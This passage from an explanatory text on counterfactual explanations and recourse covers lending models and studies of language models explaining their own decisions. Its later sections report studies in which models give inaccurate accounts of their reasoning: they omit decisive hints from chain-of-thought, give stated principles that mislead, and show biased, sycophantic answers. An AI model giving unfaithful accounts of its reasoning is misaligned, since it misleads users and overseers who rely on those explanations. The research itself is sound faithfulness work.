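Many heuristics are randomized, so the same person can get different advice on different runs. If the bank undoes B's differences in a random order, it will report two changes to B in two-thirds of the runs and three in the rest. Both answers are true, but B may reasonably wonder why they differ. The bank can keep its answer consistent by fixing the random choices in advance, or by storing its first answer and repeating it.

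This doesn't help when two very similar people compare their answers. Suppose the lender that uses income and savings has two approved applicants on file, one with an income of £32,000 and savings of £10,000, the other with £20,000 and £22,000. Of two new applicants, one has an income of £20,100 and savings of £10,000, and the other has £20,000 and £10,100. If distance is the total difference in pounds, each is slightly closer to a different approved applicant.

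The lender then tells one applicant to raise her income to £32,000 and the other to raise his savings to £22,000. After it trims both answers by halving, she needs £9,900 more income and he needs £4,900 more savings. Raising her savings by £4,950 would also have been enough, but the lender never tells her this.

Exact methods can be unstable too. Applicant A can be approved with either a clean record or savings, and a solver may return either. If the two changes were at slightly different distances from the original application, a small difference between applicants could decide which was closer. Showing several routes reduces this problem because similar people are then more likely to see the same options.

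Advice that takes an applicant only just past the threshold is also fragile, because a small shortfall can mean another refusal. *Target-confidence Recourse Using tSeTlin machines* (Abeyrathna, El Mekkaoui and colleagues, 2026) lets the user choose how confident the model should be in the new decision. At the lender above, the nearest approval with a score of 0.8 requires an income of £24,800 and savings of £19,500, compared with £22,000 and £14,000 for a score of 0.5. The applicant has to move more than twice as far to reach the higher score.

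Abeyrathna and colleagues report perfect robustness on several benchmarks, but the largest real dataset had only 306 breast-cancer patients and three features. Their method also uses a special kind of rule-based model, so the results may not carry over to an existing neural network.

So far, the unstable advice has been accidental, but a developer can also deliberately train a model so that counterfactual searches give misleading results.

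## Counterfactual questions put to language models

The lending models discussed so far take a fixed list of features and always return the same decision for the same list. A language model takes free text and can give different answers to the same text on different runs. Suppose a clerk writes a 200-word summary of each loan application, and a language model uses it to output "approve" or "refuse". Applicant A disputes one sentence in their summary, "The applicant missed two card payments in March". The bank can still edit the summary and run the model again, but it has to decide what to edit and how many times to run each version.

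### Features and edits in a text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token is the smallest possible feature, but changing one often leaves a misspelt word or a meaningless sentence. People ask about facts, which may take up a whole sentence or appear in several places. If A's summary also mentions "recent arrears", correcting only the disputed sentence would leave the summary inconsistent, so the bank has to change both passages together and count them as one feature.

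Grammar can also reveal some facts that a text doesn't state. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) had two models write versions of a text without the person's race and gender. GPT-4.1 never mentioned either explicitly, but between 18% and 33% of its versions still contained gendered pronouns, so someone has to check automatic edits.

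Deleting a fact and replacing it answer different questions. Deleting the sentence about missed payments shows the bank how the model decides when the text doesn't mention them. A wants to know how the model would decide with a clean record, which the bank can test by replacing the sentence with "The applicant has never missed a card payment". Deleting a single word can also reverse a fact. For example, removing "not" from "has not missed a payment" turns a clean record into a missed payment.

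Mentioning a person's gender and race can change a language model's answer considerably. Christian and Mazor took 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as a loan or a promotion, and wrote eight versions of each, one for every combination of two genders and four races. A ninth version mentioned neither gender nor race. They measured answers in logits, the logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no". On average, the eight versions differed from the ninth by 1.34 logits for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and by 3.85 for GPT-4.1. An increase of 1.34 logits raises a 50% chance of "yes" to 79%, and an increase of 3.85 raises it to 98%.

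Qwen's answers also became more favourable overall when the text mentioned race and gender. Deleting "woman" would therefore mix the effect of being a woman with the effect of mentioning gender. An auditor who suspects discrimination should replace "woman" with "man" and adjust only the grammar that depends on it.

The edited text must also read naturally. If a deletion leaves a broken sentence, the model may respond to the awkward wording rather than the missing fact. This is the text equivalent of an implausible counterfactual. Rewriting the passage for fluency can introduce other changes, so the bank should compare the two versions word by word before giving them to the model.

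### Necessity as a difference in rates

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token and usually picks one at random according to these probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero the model picks the likeliest token every time, and the one-feature test works much as it did before. Chat systems normally use a higher temperature, so one run of each version can mislead. The useful quantity is a difference between two rates:

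effect = P(refuse, original text) − P(refuse, edited text)

Suppose the bank runs each version 100 times. The model refuses A in 90 runs with the disputed sentence and in 60 runs with the corrected one, a difference of 30 percentage points. With p₁ and p₂ for the two rates and n for the number of runs of each version, a standard 95% interval is:

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 · √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

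This gives a difference in refusal rates of 0.30 ± 0.11, or 19 to 41 percentage points. The disputed sentence clearly makes refusal more likely, but without it the model would still refuse A more often than not. If the two rates are exact, at least 30 of every 90 refusals depended on the sentence, but the rates don't show whether A's original refusal was one of them.

If the corrected version had led to 87 refusals, the difference would be three points and the interval would run from −6 to 12. The bank could then tell A that the sentence probably changed the refusal rate by no more than 12 points, but it could not say that the sentence had no effect. Estimating a difference to within five points can take about 770 runs of each version.

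When the model answers in one word and its provider reveals the token probabilities, a single run of each version is enough to give both rates. Christian and Mazor measured their effects this way. This method doesn't work if the model writes out its reasoning first, because the reasoning varies from run to run and affects the answer.

### What the runs cost

If A asks which words mattered without naming a sentence, the bank has to search for them. A 200-word summary has 200 single-word deletions, 19,900 pairs and 1,313,400 triples, and each needs at least one run. At illustrative prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a run with a one-word answer costs about $0.0006 if the summary and its instructions total 300 tokens. If the model first writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the run costs about $0.0106.

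| Words deleted | Versions | One-word answer, one run each | One-word answer, 100 runs each | With reasoning, one run each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one | 200 | $0.12 | $12 | $2 |
| two | 19,900 | $12 | $1,194 | $211 |
| three | 1,313,400 | $788 | $78,804 | $13,922 |

These costs are proportional to the provider's prices. Testing one disputed sentence takes two versions, so 100 runs of each cost 12 cents without reasoning and about $2 with it.

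Testing word replacements costs far more than testing deletions. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about ten million ways to replace a single word in the summary, and running the model once for each would cost about $6,000. Most of the replacements would produce nonsense, and the search would still miss any change that needs a longer phrase.

Working with whole sentences is cheaper and fits people's questions better. If the summary has 12 sentences, there are 298 ways to delete up to three of them, and 100 runs of each cost about $18. Deleting pairs is worthwhile because a text often contains the same information twice. If "missed two card payments" and "recent arrears" are each enough to cause a refusal, deleting only one of them changes nothing, just as no single change reversed B's refusal.

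Searching through many versions also produces false positives. If none of the 200 words mattered, about ten of the 95% intervals would still exclude zero by chance. The bank should therefore rerun any promising edit and report only the new counts.

### Asking the model what would have changed its answer

Users of a chat system can ask the model what would have had to be different for its output to change. This seems easier than other methods, and the model readily generates a fluent answer, but the answer is a prediction about a run that hasn't taken place.

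Christian and Mazor gave language models text that included a person's race and gender, and asked what the models would have decided without knowing either. This instruction moved the models' answers further from the ones they gave when the text omitted these facts. The average gap grew from 1.34 to 5.46 logits for Qwen and from 3.85 to 9.24 for GPT-4.1. The instruction did reduce some differences between groups, so an auditor who checked only group averages might have thought it worked.

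They also placed a redacted version in the same conversation and told the models to consider only that. The gaps were still 3.81 and 7.25 logits. Supplying the answer of a fresh copy that had read only the redacted text helped, since both models mostly adopted it. But the bank would then already have the blind answer and could use it directly.

#### Valid or minimal, but seldom both

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested whether models can describe the smallest change that would reverse their own answer. They wrote short descriptions of people or houses with two to four features, covering every combination of values. In one dataset of 1,920 cases, the models judged whether a person of a given age and education earned over $50,000. Each of seven models answered every case, so the researchers knew the smallest change that would reverse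 each answer. They then asked the model for a counterfactual and gave that counterfactual back to it in a new conversation.

When asked simply for a counterfactual, the language models gave valid answers 97% of the time on the income data, averaged across models. But across all three datasets, only 2.9% of answers made the smallest possible change. OpenAI's o3 always gave a valid answer, but on the heart-disease data its changes exceeded the smallest valid change by an average of half the dataset's span. On the house data, when asked to describe a house worth over $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest house with the most rooms and floors in 46% of cases.

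When the models were asked for the smallest change, average validity on the income data fell to 36%. The valid answers were now close to the minimum, but most answers changed too little to alter the decision. The share that made exactly the minimum change rose only to 14.9%, and no model exceeded 32% on any dataset.

The trade-off comes from guessing where the decision changes. Suppose a model approves applicants with incomes of £34,000 or more, and an applicant earns £30,000. If she is told she needs £80,000, that income would be approved, but it is far more than she needs. If she is told £31,000, she would still be rejected. Running the model removes the trade-off, because the bank can test both figures and then find the threshold by repeatedly halving the interval between them, as before.

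Mayne and colleagues ruled out two simpler explanations for the failed counterfactuals: that the models couldn't measure distance, and that random variation moved the boundary between the two answers. In all 1,000 trials, o3 correctly picked the closest of four cases. When the researchers put the income question to Llama 3.3 70B in 50 different wordings, its answers varied only in a narrow band near the boundary, and 91.4% of its failed counterfactuals failed under all 50. In 30 reasoning traces from another model, they found no attempt to predict the model's own answer. A prompt that explicitly asked for such predictions raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

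#### Results on ordinary text

*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tested seven open models on six datasets, including film reviews, census descriptions and school mathematics. The share of valid counterfactuals depended heavily on the task, ranging from 42% to 99% on film reviews but never exceeding 13% on mathematics with a plain request.

In one example, a model correctly calculated that a box of sweets weighed 16 pounds. The researchers then asked it to change the problem so that its answer would be 25. It raised the starting weight from two pounds to three, which makes the correct answer 22. When given the new problem, it answered 26. A starting weight of 3.5 pounds would have made the correct answer 25.

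The paper reports that smaller models tended to produce valid counterfactuals more often, but its tables don't support this as a general rule. With a plain request, the larger Llama model produced them more often than the smaller one on all six datasets, and results for the other two model families were mixed.

Checking a counterfactual in the same conversation can also give the wrong result. For one Mistral model, none of the mathematics counterfactuals worked in a new conversation, but 86% appeared to work when the earlier exchange, which contained the target answer, was still visible. In other cases the earlier exchange lowered the success rate, so users can't correct for it by assuming it always raises the rate.

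Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, ran a similar test on ten Llama and Qwen models with between one billion and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They asked for minimal edits to film reviews and to short texts that did or didn't imply a given statement. These are the shares of edits that reversed the model's answer, averaged over three ways of asking:

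| Task | Model family | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Llama | 4% | 89% |
| Film reviews | Qwen | 12% | 87% |
| Implied statements | Llama | 20% | 89% |
| Implied statements | Qwen | 51% | 94% |

The largest models do far better here than in the 2025 experiments with age and income, but the tasks differ. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" reverses the sentiment of most film reviews, whereas no single word reveals a model's income threshold. Kalyvas and colleagues also measured only how much of the original text was kept, so their results don't show how much smaller the edits could have been.

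Their results show a milder form of the same trade-off. In one condition, the models first listed the words behind their answer and then changed only those. The edits became smaller and more closely matched the passages that human readers had marked as evidence, but they often worked less well. For the largest Qwen model on film reviews, the success rate fell from 94% to 83%. An explanation can therefore look more convincing while describing the model less accurately.

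All three studies of self-generated counterfactuals used models from 2025 or earlier, so their percentages may not hold for current systems.

#### Training models to predict their own changes

Ordinary training does little to reward a model for predicting its own answers, but developers can add this as a task. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-8B with and without a passage such as a hint or a statement of the user's role. They then trained it to predict how its response would change without the passage, using the real runs to determine the correct answers.

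This training also changed some of the model's behaviour, so the correct answers it was trained on became slightly out of date. Where the old and new behaviour differed and the model's explanation matched one of them, it matched the new behaviour in 79% of cases on questions with hints, 82% on moral judgements and 63% on refusals of requests. If the model had only memorised the training answers, it would have kept describing its old behaviour. The explanations followed the new behaviour only when the training also kept the model's ordinary answers close to the original ones.

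*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) used similar data, in which some hints gave the answer to a "previous, unrelated question". Both studies trained models on kinds of passage the researchers chose in advance, so they don't show that a model trained this way could answer counterfactual questions about whatever fact a user names.

Researchers also disagree about whether success at such tasks involves any access to the model's own workings. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) found that, in the tests it examined, a linear probe (a weighted sum computed only from a numerical representation of the input) predicted the answers as well as the model did. For A, this dispute matters less than the error rate, and any single prediction can be checked by actually running the model.

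### Whether the stated reasoning mentions a decisive hint

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a user may hope to find the decisive fact there. Researchers test whether it appears by planting hints. They run a multiple-choice question without a hint and then with one, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the answer switches to B, the hint was decisive by the same logic as the one-feature test, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it.

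In 2025, Anthropic researchers ran this test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), the models acknowledged some types of hint in as few as 25% of cases. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested open-weight reasoning models and found an overall acknowledgment rate of 69.7% when one language model judged the texts and 82.6% when a different automatic procedure did. For hints that appealed to the user's opinion, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points. The percentages therefore depend partly on what counts as a mention, which makes comparisons between studies unreliable.

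Both 2026 papers also found that models often acknowledged a hint in their reasoning but not in their final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* reports that models almost never acknowledged a hint only in the answer. Many chat systems hide the full reasoning or show only a summary, so users may not see the acknowledgment.

A model's reasoning can mention a fact that had no effect on its answer and leave out one that did. If a user suspects that a particular remark in a prompt affected the answer, running the prompt without it is a better test than searching the reasoning for it.

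### Whether an explanation helps predict other answers

Hint tests work only on models that follow hints, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) argues that advanced models now do so less often. The paper uses a broader test called counterfactual simulatability, which measures whether an explanation helps a reader predict the model's answers to changed inputs. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) defined two measures for this. Generality measures how far the explanation reaches beyond the original input, and precision measures how often the reader's predictions are right.

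A reader might predict many answers correctly without any explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore has the reader predict twice, first from the original question and answer alone, then with the explanation added. Mayne, Kang and colleagues do the same and express the gain as a share of the possible improvement:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

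If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the explanation has removed 30% of the errors.

One study tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Most pairs consisted of real records that differed in at most two features, which avoided unnatural edits. Five language models, at least three of them also among the 18, served as readers. Explanations reduced the readers' errors by 11% to 37%, depending on the model. The average reduction was smallest on moral dilemmas, at 6%, and largest on diabetes, at 43%.

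Random variation in a model's answers limits these gains, because no reader can reliably predict it. For Qwen3-32B, a reader who knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have gained 78%, compared with the 36% that its explanations provided. Most of the shortfall therefore came from the explanations rather than from random variation.

When Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, readers still got about nine-tenths of the benefit. The gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family, and by 1.7 to 3.0 points for the other families. The researchers take this drop, which is consistent across families, as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves.

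Explanations misled all five readers in 7.7% of cases for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Anyone relying on the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue.

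Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested both human and language-model readers and found that explanations helped both. Explanations raised accuracy by about 30 points for a weaker language-model reader and 15 for a stronger one. Part of this gain may come from guessing more often. Without explanations, the weaker reader scored only 40.5% on one set of yes-or-no questions, below the 50% expected from random guessing, which suggests that declining to guess counted as an error.

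Developers can also train models to give faithful reasoning. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes a method that labels a model's reasoning as faithful if another model can use it to predict the first model's answers to changed inputs, and unfaithful if not. The method then uses the labelled examples as training data.

### What a chat system can tell its users today

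When the user names a fact, the system can report a comparison of actual model runs. A could learn that the model refused in 90 of 100 runs with the disputed sentence and 60 of 100 with the corrected one. The answer should show both texts, because A may object to the way the bank rewrote the sentence. It should also identify the model version, since the rates may change after an update.

The provider should build this comparison into the software rather than leave it to the model. Christian and Mazor gave their models a tool for running a fresh copy of themselves. When asked what they would have decided without knowing a person's race and gender, GPT-4.1 used the tool in 35% of cases and Qwen in 8%.

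If the user wants to know what would have led to another answer, the model can propose an edit and the software can test it in a new conversation. The software can then undo parts of the edit and test the result again, which takes a modest number of runs for a short text. It should tell the user how often the final edit worked and warn that a smaller one may exist, because free text has too many possible wordings to rule them all out.

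An explanation the model writes without any reruns can still suggest which facts to test. The system should label it as untested, since even the better models sometimes give misleading explanations.

Users can run the comparison themselves by pasting the prompt, with and without the sentence in question, into separate new conversations with any memory feature switched off. A few runs will reveal only large effects. If the model refuses nine times out of ten with the sentence and six times out of ten without it, the 95% interval for the difference in refusal rates runs from −6 to 66 percentage points, so the user can't yet tell whether the sentence made any difference.

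## What people learn from the answers

A bank can give B a true and carefully tested answer that B misunderstands. Researchers seldom check for this. The review *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) found that only 21% of studies of counterfactual methods tested them on people, a figure cited by Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*. The review also points out that the preference for explanations with few changes is based on intuition rather than user studies.

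### Predicting the model and making better decisions

One way to measure understanding is to ask people what the model will do in new cases, and the results of such tests conflict. Choudhury and colleagues report that in two experiments by Greta Warren, Ruth Byrne and Mark Keane, with over 330 participants, people predicted more accurately with counterfactuals than with causal explanations or no explanation. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, found no such gain. They also list van der Waa and colleagues (2021) among earlier studies that found no objective improvement in understanding.

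Röber and colleagues had 236 people estimate house prices with a model's help. Each person received either no explanation, SHAP scores, an ordinary counterfactual, or a counterfactual that gave a range for each feature instead of a single value. The counterfactuals described how the house would have to differ for the predicted price to be 50,000 lower.

For the first 20 houses, participants saw the model's prediction and the explanation, then estimated the true price. These are the differences in their errors compared with the group that had no explanation, in standard deviations of a transformed error measure:

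| Explanation | Difference in error | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP scores | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| single-value counterfactual | −0.12 | 0.08 |
| counterfactual with ranges | −0.16 | below 0.05 |

The data support a small benefit from ranges over no explanation, but single values may help almost as much. The differences between the three types of explanation were not significant, and the estimates for ranges and single values are only 0.04 apart. These results do not support the statement in the paper's abstract that ranges are clearly superior to the other explanations.

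For the next 20 houses, participants estimated both the true price and the model's prediction before seeing either. The four groups did equally well, so anything they had learned about individual houses from the explanations didn't help them anticipate the model's predictions.

In the last 30 trials, participants chose whether to rely on the model or on themselves. When all ten features were visible, those who had seen ranges chose the model more often than those who had seen no explanation. The difference disappeared when three features were hidden. The model was usually more accurate than the participants, so relying on it was sensible. But Röber and colleagues didn't vary the model's accuracy, so the ranges might have made people trust a bad model just as much.

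People's own ratings are a poor substitute for such tests. Röber and colleagues write that participants have consistently favoured counterfactuals in studies of self-reported usefulness and satisfaction, but that objective results are mixed. Even the ratings aren't always favourable. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study of loan decisions, participants understood counterfactuals less well than feature-based explanations (p = 0.015), although six called the counterfactuals helpful and easy to read.

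### Whether the smallest change helps more

Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, tested whether people learn more from close counterfactuals or from plausible ones. Participants ran an imaginary zoo for aliens. In each of 12 rounds, they chose up to six leaves from each of five plants, and the number of aliens grew or shrank depending on the diet. After every second round, they saw diets that would have worked better. One group saw the closest better diet, and the other saw only diets that appeared in the model's training data, which the study defined as plausible.

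Among the 74 players who passed the quality checks, those who saw the closest diets ended up with more aliens than those who saw the plausible diets, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The difference was significant only in the last two rounds, where it was 0.69 and 1.10 standard deviations, a medium and a large effect. Averaged over the whole game, it was not significant. Both groups rated the feedback as about equally helpful, so a satisfaction survey alone would not have revealed the difference.

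The players knew nothing about alien diets, so the plausible counterfactuals can't have looked more natural to them. But they could notice that these counterfactuals suggested larger changes. The result is therefore some evidence that people learn more easily from smaller changes. It may not hold for loans, where applicants have some idea of which combinations of features are realistic.

No published experiment seems to have compared the smallest change with a slightly larger one, so a bank still can't tell from this research whether to pay for a proof that a change is the smallest. Choudhury and colleagues came closest when they asked 41 people to imagine that a lender had refused them credit and to choose between exact figures, such as an income of $5,257.29 a month, and rounded ones, such as $5,500. Participants picked the exact figure 49% of the time and the rounded one 51%, and one said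 they preferred "better numbers rather than nicer looking numbers". The even split doesn't show that people are indifferent to the size of a change, because the figures were sometimes rounded up and sometimes down.

Which features change seems to matter more. In a pilot study with 20 people, participants chose the option that was closer by the standard distance measure in only 64% of cases, when guessing would have given 50%. The standard measure treats all features as equally hard to change. For the main study, Choudhury and colleagues used each person's answers to 25 choices to estimate a weight w for every feature, then measured the distance between the original x and the changed version x′ as:

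distance = Σ wᵢ · |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| / rangeᵢ

Suppose one option raises an applicant's income by 10% of its range, and another reduces the loan by 20% of its range. With equal weights, raising income is the smaller change. If she finds income three times as hard to change as the loan, the distances become 0.3 for income and 0.2 for the loan, so reducing the loan is the smaller change. In a second session, participants chose between one option that was closer by their own weights and one that was closer by the standard measure. They chose the option closer by their own weights 80% of the time.

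Participants also rejected any option that exceeded certain limits. One would not consider a credit score above 780, because reaching it would take years of punctual payments. A model that applied these limits and then each participant's personal weights predicted 27 of 32 choices correctly, but Choudhury and colleagues had developed it from the same participants' answers.

A solver's proof that a change is the smallest possible means little to an applicant if the bank's distance measure doesn't match how difficult each change is for her. Asking her which features she could change, and how far, would probably help her more.

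Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with ratings in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*. They asked 167 people to rate 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease on five questions, including whether each was understandable, plausible and satisfying. Across all 85, neither the number of changed features nor the size of the changes had a correlation above 0.1 with the average rating.

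The paper reports that people preferred fewer and smaller changes in the mushroom dataset but fuller explanations in the obesity dataset. However, the rating scale ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and the paper doesn't mention reversing it before calculating the correlations. If the scale wasn't reversed, the results show the opposite preference for each dataset. With at most 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study could reliably detect only strong correlations, so a modest preference for small changes remains possible.

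There is also some evidence that people don't naturally think of the smallest change. *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* (2024) cites research in which people who made up their own counterfactuals described typical members of the other class rather than cases that only just belonged to it. For a refused loan applicant, that would be an ordinary successful borrower rather than someone who barely qualifies.

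### What applicants assume about the advice

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes how an applicant might misread a correct counterfactual. She is 32, earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. The bank refuses her a loan and suggests she increase her balance to $14,000. She plans to earn a little more, save $5,000 a year and apply again at 34.

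Her plan assumes that the bank will still approve her when she is two years older. She would expect a balance above $14,000 to be at least as good, and probably wouldn't worry about being $100 short. She might also tell a friend in a similar position to save another $10,000. The counterfactual guarantees none of this, even if the bank never retrains its network.

A small network is enough to break all these assumptions. Let b be the balance in thousands of dollars and a the applicant's age, and suppose the network approves if this score is at least 0:

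relu(b − 13) − 3·relu(b − 16) − ½·relu(a − 32) − 1

| What happens | Age | Balance | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| she follows the advice at once | 32 | $14,000 | 0 | approve |
| she saves more than the bank suggested | 32 | $20,000 | −6 | refuse |
| she falls $100 short | 32 | $13,900 | −0.1 | refuse |
| she takes two years | 34 | $14,000 | −1 | refuse |

The last row also applies to a 34-year-old friend who has $4,000 today and saves another $10,000. At that age, the network approves only balances from $15,000 to $16,500.

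A bank probably wouldn't choose such a rule deliberately, but the applicant can't tell from the counterfactual whether its model behaves this way. Günther and colleagues show a similar pattern in an ordinary random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) that they trained on US census data to predict income. Working slightly more hours than the counterfactual suggested could bring back the unfavourable prediction.

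Their proposed remedy is an explanation card, a short text that accompanies the counterfactual and tells the reader what can be concluded from it. One card, based on a German credit dataset, advises a refused applicant to open a savings account and put 100 Deutschmarks in it. It then discloses that:

- the advice holds for any savings above 100 Deutschmarks, but only if the applicant doesn't open a checking account
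- housing and other credits don't affect the result
- changes in other features, such as the applicant's job or number of dependants, may lead to another refusal
- the same advice applies to people under 26.5 with no checking account and less than 100 Deutschmarks in savings

The advice on another card is for someone with a bachelor's degree to get a master's and work 32 hours a week instead of 25, so that the model predicts a higher income. According to the card, this works only if they don't go beyond a master's. Few people would otherwise guess that a doctorate could undo the result.

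Both cards come from decision trees, where this information takes almost no computation. Each test on the path to the favourable leaf limits one feature, and together the limits describe a region where every case gets the same decision. For a neural network, the bank would need a verifier to prove that a whole region leads to approval. If only one numeric feature varies, the bank can use the breakpoints of the network's ReLU units, as in the earlier loan-length example.

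A useful card would give the 32-year-old a target of $16,000. The network approves that balance at every age from 32 to 36, whereas $14,000 is enough only at 32. From 37, no balance would be enough. The better target requires another $2,000 in savings, so it isn't the smallest change that would get her approved.

This conflict is a general one. Günther and colleagues call a counterfactual x_C stable if there is a box around it, with lower limits l and upper limits u, in which every case reaches the approval threshold t:

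f(x) ≥ t for every x with l < x < u

A counterfactual is stable around the input if the same change also works for everyone in a box around the original applicant. A counterfactual with neither kind of stability is provably uninformative about a continuous model. The model must give the stated result at that one point, but it could still give any results in any finite list of other cases. Either kind of stability rules out some of these possibilities.

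With numeric features, an exact smallest change has neither kind of stability because it leaves the applicant right at the approval threshold. Every box around the counterfactual contains refusals, and if everyone in a box around her original file made the same change, some would still be refused. By this standard, she learns more from a slightly larger change with a stated region than from the smallest change alone.

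A proof that a change is the smallest one adds a different kind of information, because it shows that no smaller change would alter the decision. This can save an applicant from wasting effort on smaller changes, but only if the bank tells her that they would fail.

Nobody has yet shown that the cards prevent misreadings, and Günther and colleagues leave user studies to future work. A card also takes longer to read than a single sentence. However, Günther and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by VanNostrand and colleagues as evidence that people understand regions more easily than single points, which fits the modest benefit of ranges in the house-price study.

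### How people may read "necessary"

The experiments described here didn't test how people interpret a statement that a fact was or wasn't necessary, so the misreadings below are inferences from how people ordinarily use the word "necessary".

B may take "not necessary" to mean "irrelevant". If the bank tells A that the payment record was necessary, A may conclude that it was the only cause, even though the missing savings were necessary too.

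A could also hear "necessary to the refusal" as "you need a clean record to be approved". This is false, because savings would have been enough without a clean record. The confusion can arise because "necessary" in everyday speech describes something nobody can do without, which differs from its technical sense. The bank can avoid the word by telling A, "Either a clean payment record or savings would have been enough to change the decision."

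The alien zoo provides indirect evidence that people find it hard to work out which features matter from counterfactuals alone. Plant 2 made the aliens multiply, but only if the diet also contained one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four leaves of plant 5. The other two plants had no effect. After the game, players were asked which plants were relevant. Those who had seen the closest counterfactuals classified an average of 2.85 of the five plants correctly, which was not significantly different from the 2.5 expected from guessing. The other group averaged 3.21, which was better than chance, although it ended the game with fewer aliens.

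Because the zoo's rule contains an "or", a player whose diet meets both conditions can stop meeting either one without any effect. The same kind of overlap hides the importance of B's job. Kuhl and colleagues didn't test whether this overlap caused the confusion, but their results show that people can act well on counterfactuals without being able to name the features that matter. An applicant who wants to know whether a particular fact counted should get a direct answer.

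A simple experiment could test the effect of the wording. Researchers could tell half the participants that B's missing job was "not necessary" and the other half that "a job alone would not have changed the decision", then ask both groups whether the missing job had counted against B.

### Volunteers with nothing at stake

Some of the disappointing results may be due to how the experiments were run. Röber and colleagues' participants completed 70 trials in about 25 minutes for £1.50 and a chance to win a £50 gift card. Some may have skimmed the explanations, which would hide a real benefit. The researchers excluded people who failed their quality checks, but they acknowledge this risk.

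Whether explanations help may also depend on the design of the task. Kuhl and colleagues contrast their game with an earlier experiment by Lim and colleagues, in which explanations of this kind did not improve performance. Lim's participants studied explanations about features called A, B and C and then took a test, while players of the zoo game had a concrete goal and could try out what they had learned in the next round. Kuhl and colleagues suspect that this interaction helped, but they didn't test its effect separately.

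Neither design resembles the experience of being refused a loan. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) argues that a proper test requires people who feel unfairly treated by a machine's decision about their own lives, and notes that recourse research had no such tests at the time. Choudhury and colleagues' participants only imagined being refused, so they could choose a second degree or a smaller loan without facing the consequences.

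Higher stakes could make misreadings rarer or more common among real applicants. They may read more carefully because they have more to lose, but someone who badly needs a loan may also be more inclined to treat a suggested figure as a promise. Real applicants also usually receive only one explanation, whereas participants in the house-price study saw dozens and learned the true price after each of the first 40 houses.

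The experiments also measure things that many applicants don't need. To dispute a payment record, A has to understand one sentence about A's own case and use it in a complaint, which doesn't require predicting how the network would treat other people. An explanation's failure to improve such predictions is therefore weak evidence against giving it to A. A better test would give people a decision that contains an error and count how many contest it successfully with and without the explanation. To test recourse, researchers would have to follow refused applicants until they reapply and compare how many in each group get the loan.

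## Deciding which answers can be offered

A lender has to answer the applicants it refuses before those experiments are done. It can work out in advance which answers it can prove and has the resources to compute, and word each one to claim only what it has checked. Günther and colleagues argue that this is the provider's job, because users can't be expected to know what does and doesn't follow from an explanation.

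The table below assumes a neural network with 30 features of ten values each, numeric features having been rounded.

| Query | Work on the network | What the lender can promise | Wording for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this feature necessary? | at most 9 runs | an exact answer for everyone | "A job alone would not have changed the decision." |
| Is it relevant? | a search through sets of features, with a hard check on each | a "yes" if a search finds a contrastive set containing it, but no reliable "no" | "Your lack of a job counted against you", or "We could not establish whether it did." |
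| Any valid change | one search of past cases, then at most 465 runs to trim the result | a change that works, if some approved case fits the applicant's fixed features | "This change would have sufficed. A smaller one may exist." |
| Smallest change | 3 million runs for up to three features, with no practical limit beyond that | a proof if three or fewer are enough, otherwise "at least four" | "No single change would have been enough. These two together would." |
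| Smallest plausible change | the same runs, plus a plausibility check on each change that works | the same proof, but only for combinations that pass the check | "Of the combinations we treat as realistic, this one changes the fewest details." |

Computing some of these answers also provides others. The search for small changes also confirms that some features were relevant. Its lower bound on the size of the change also applies to the smallest plausible change, because a plausibility check only removes candidates.

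### A lender with 10,000 refusals a day

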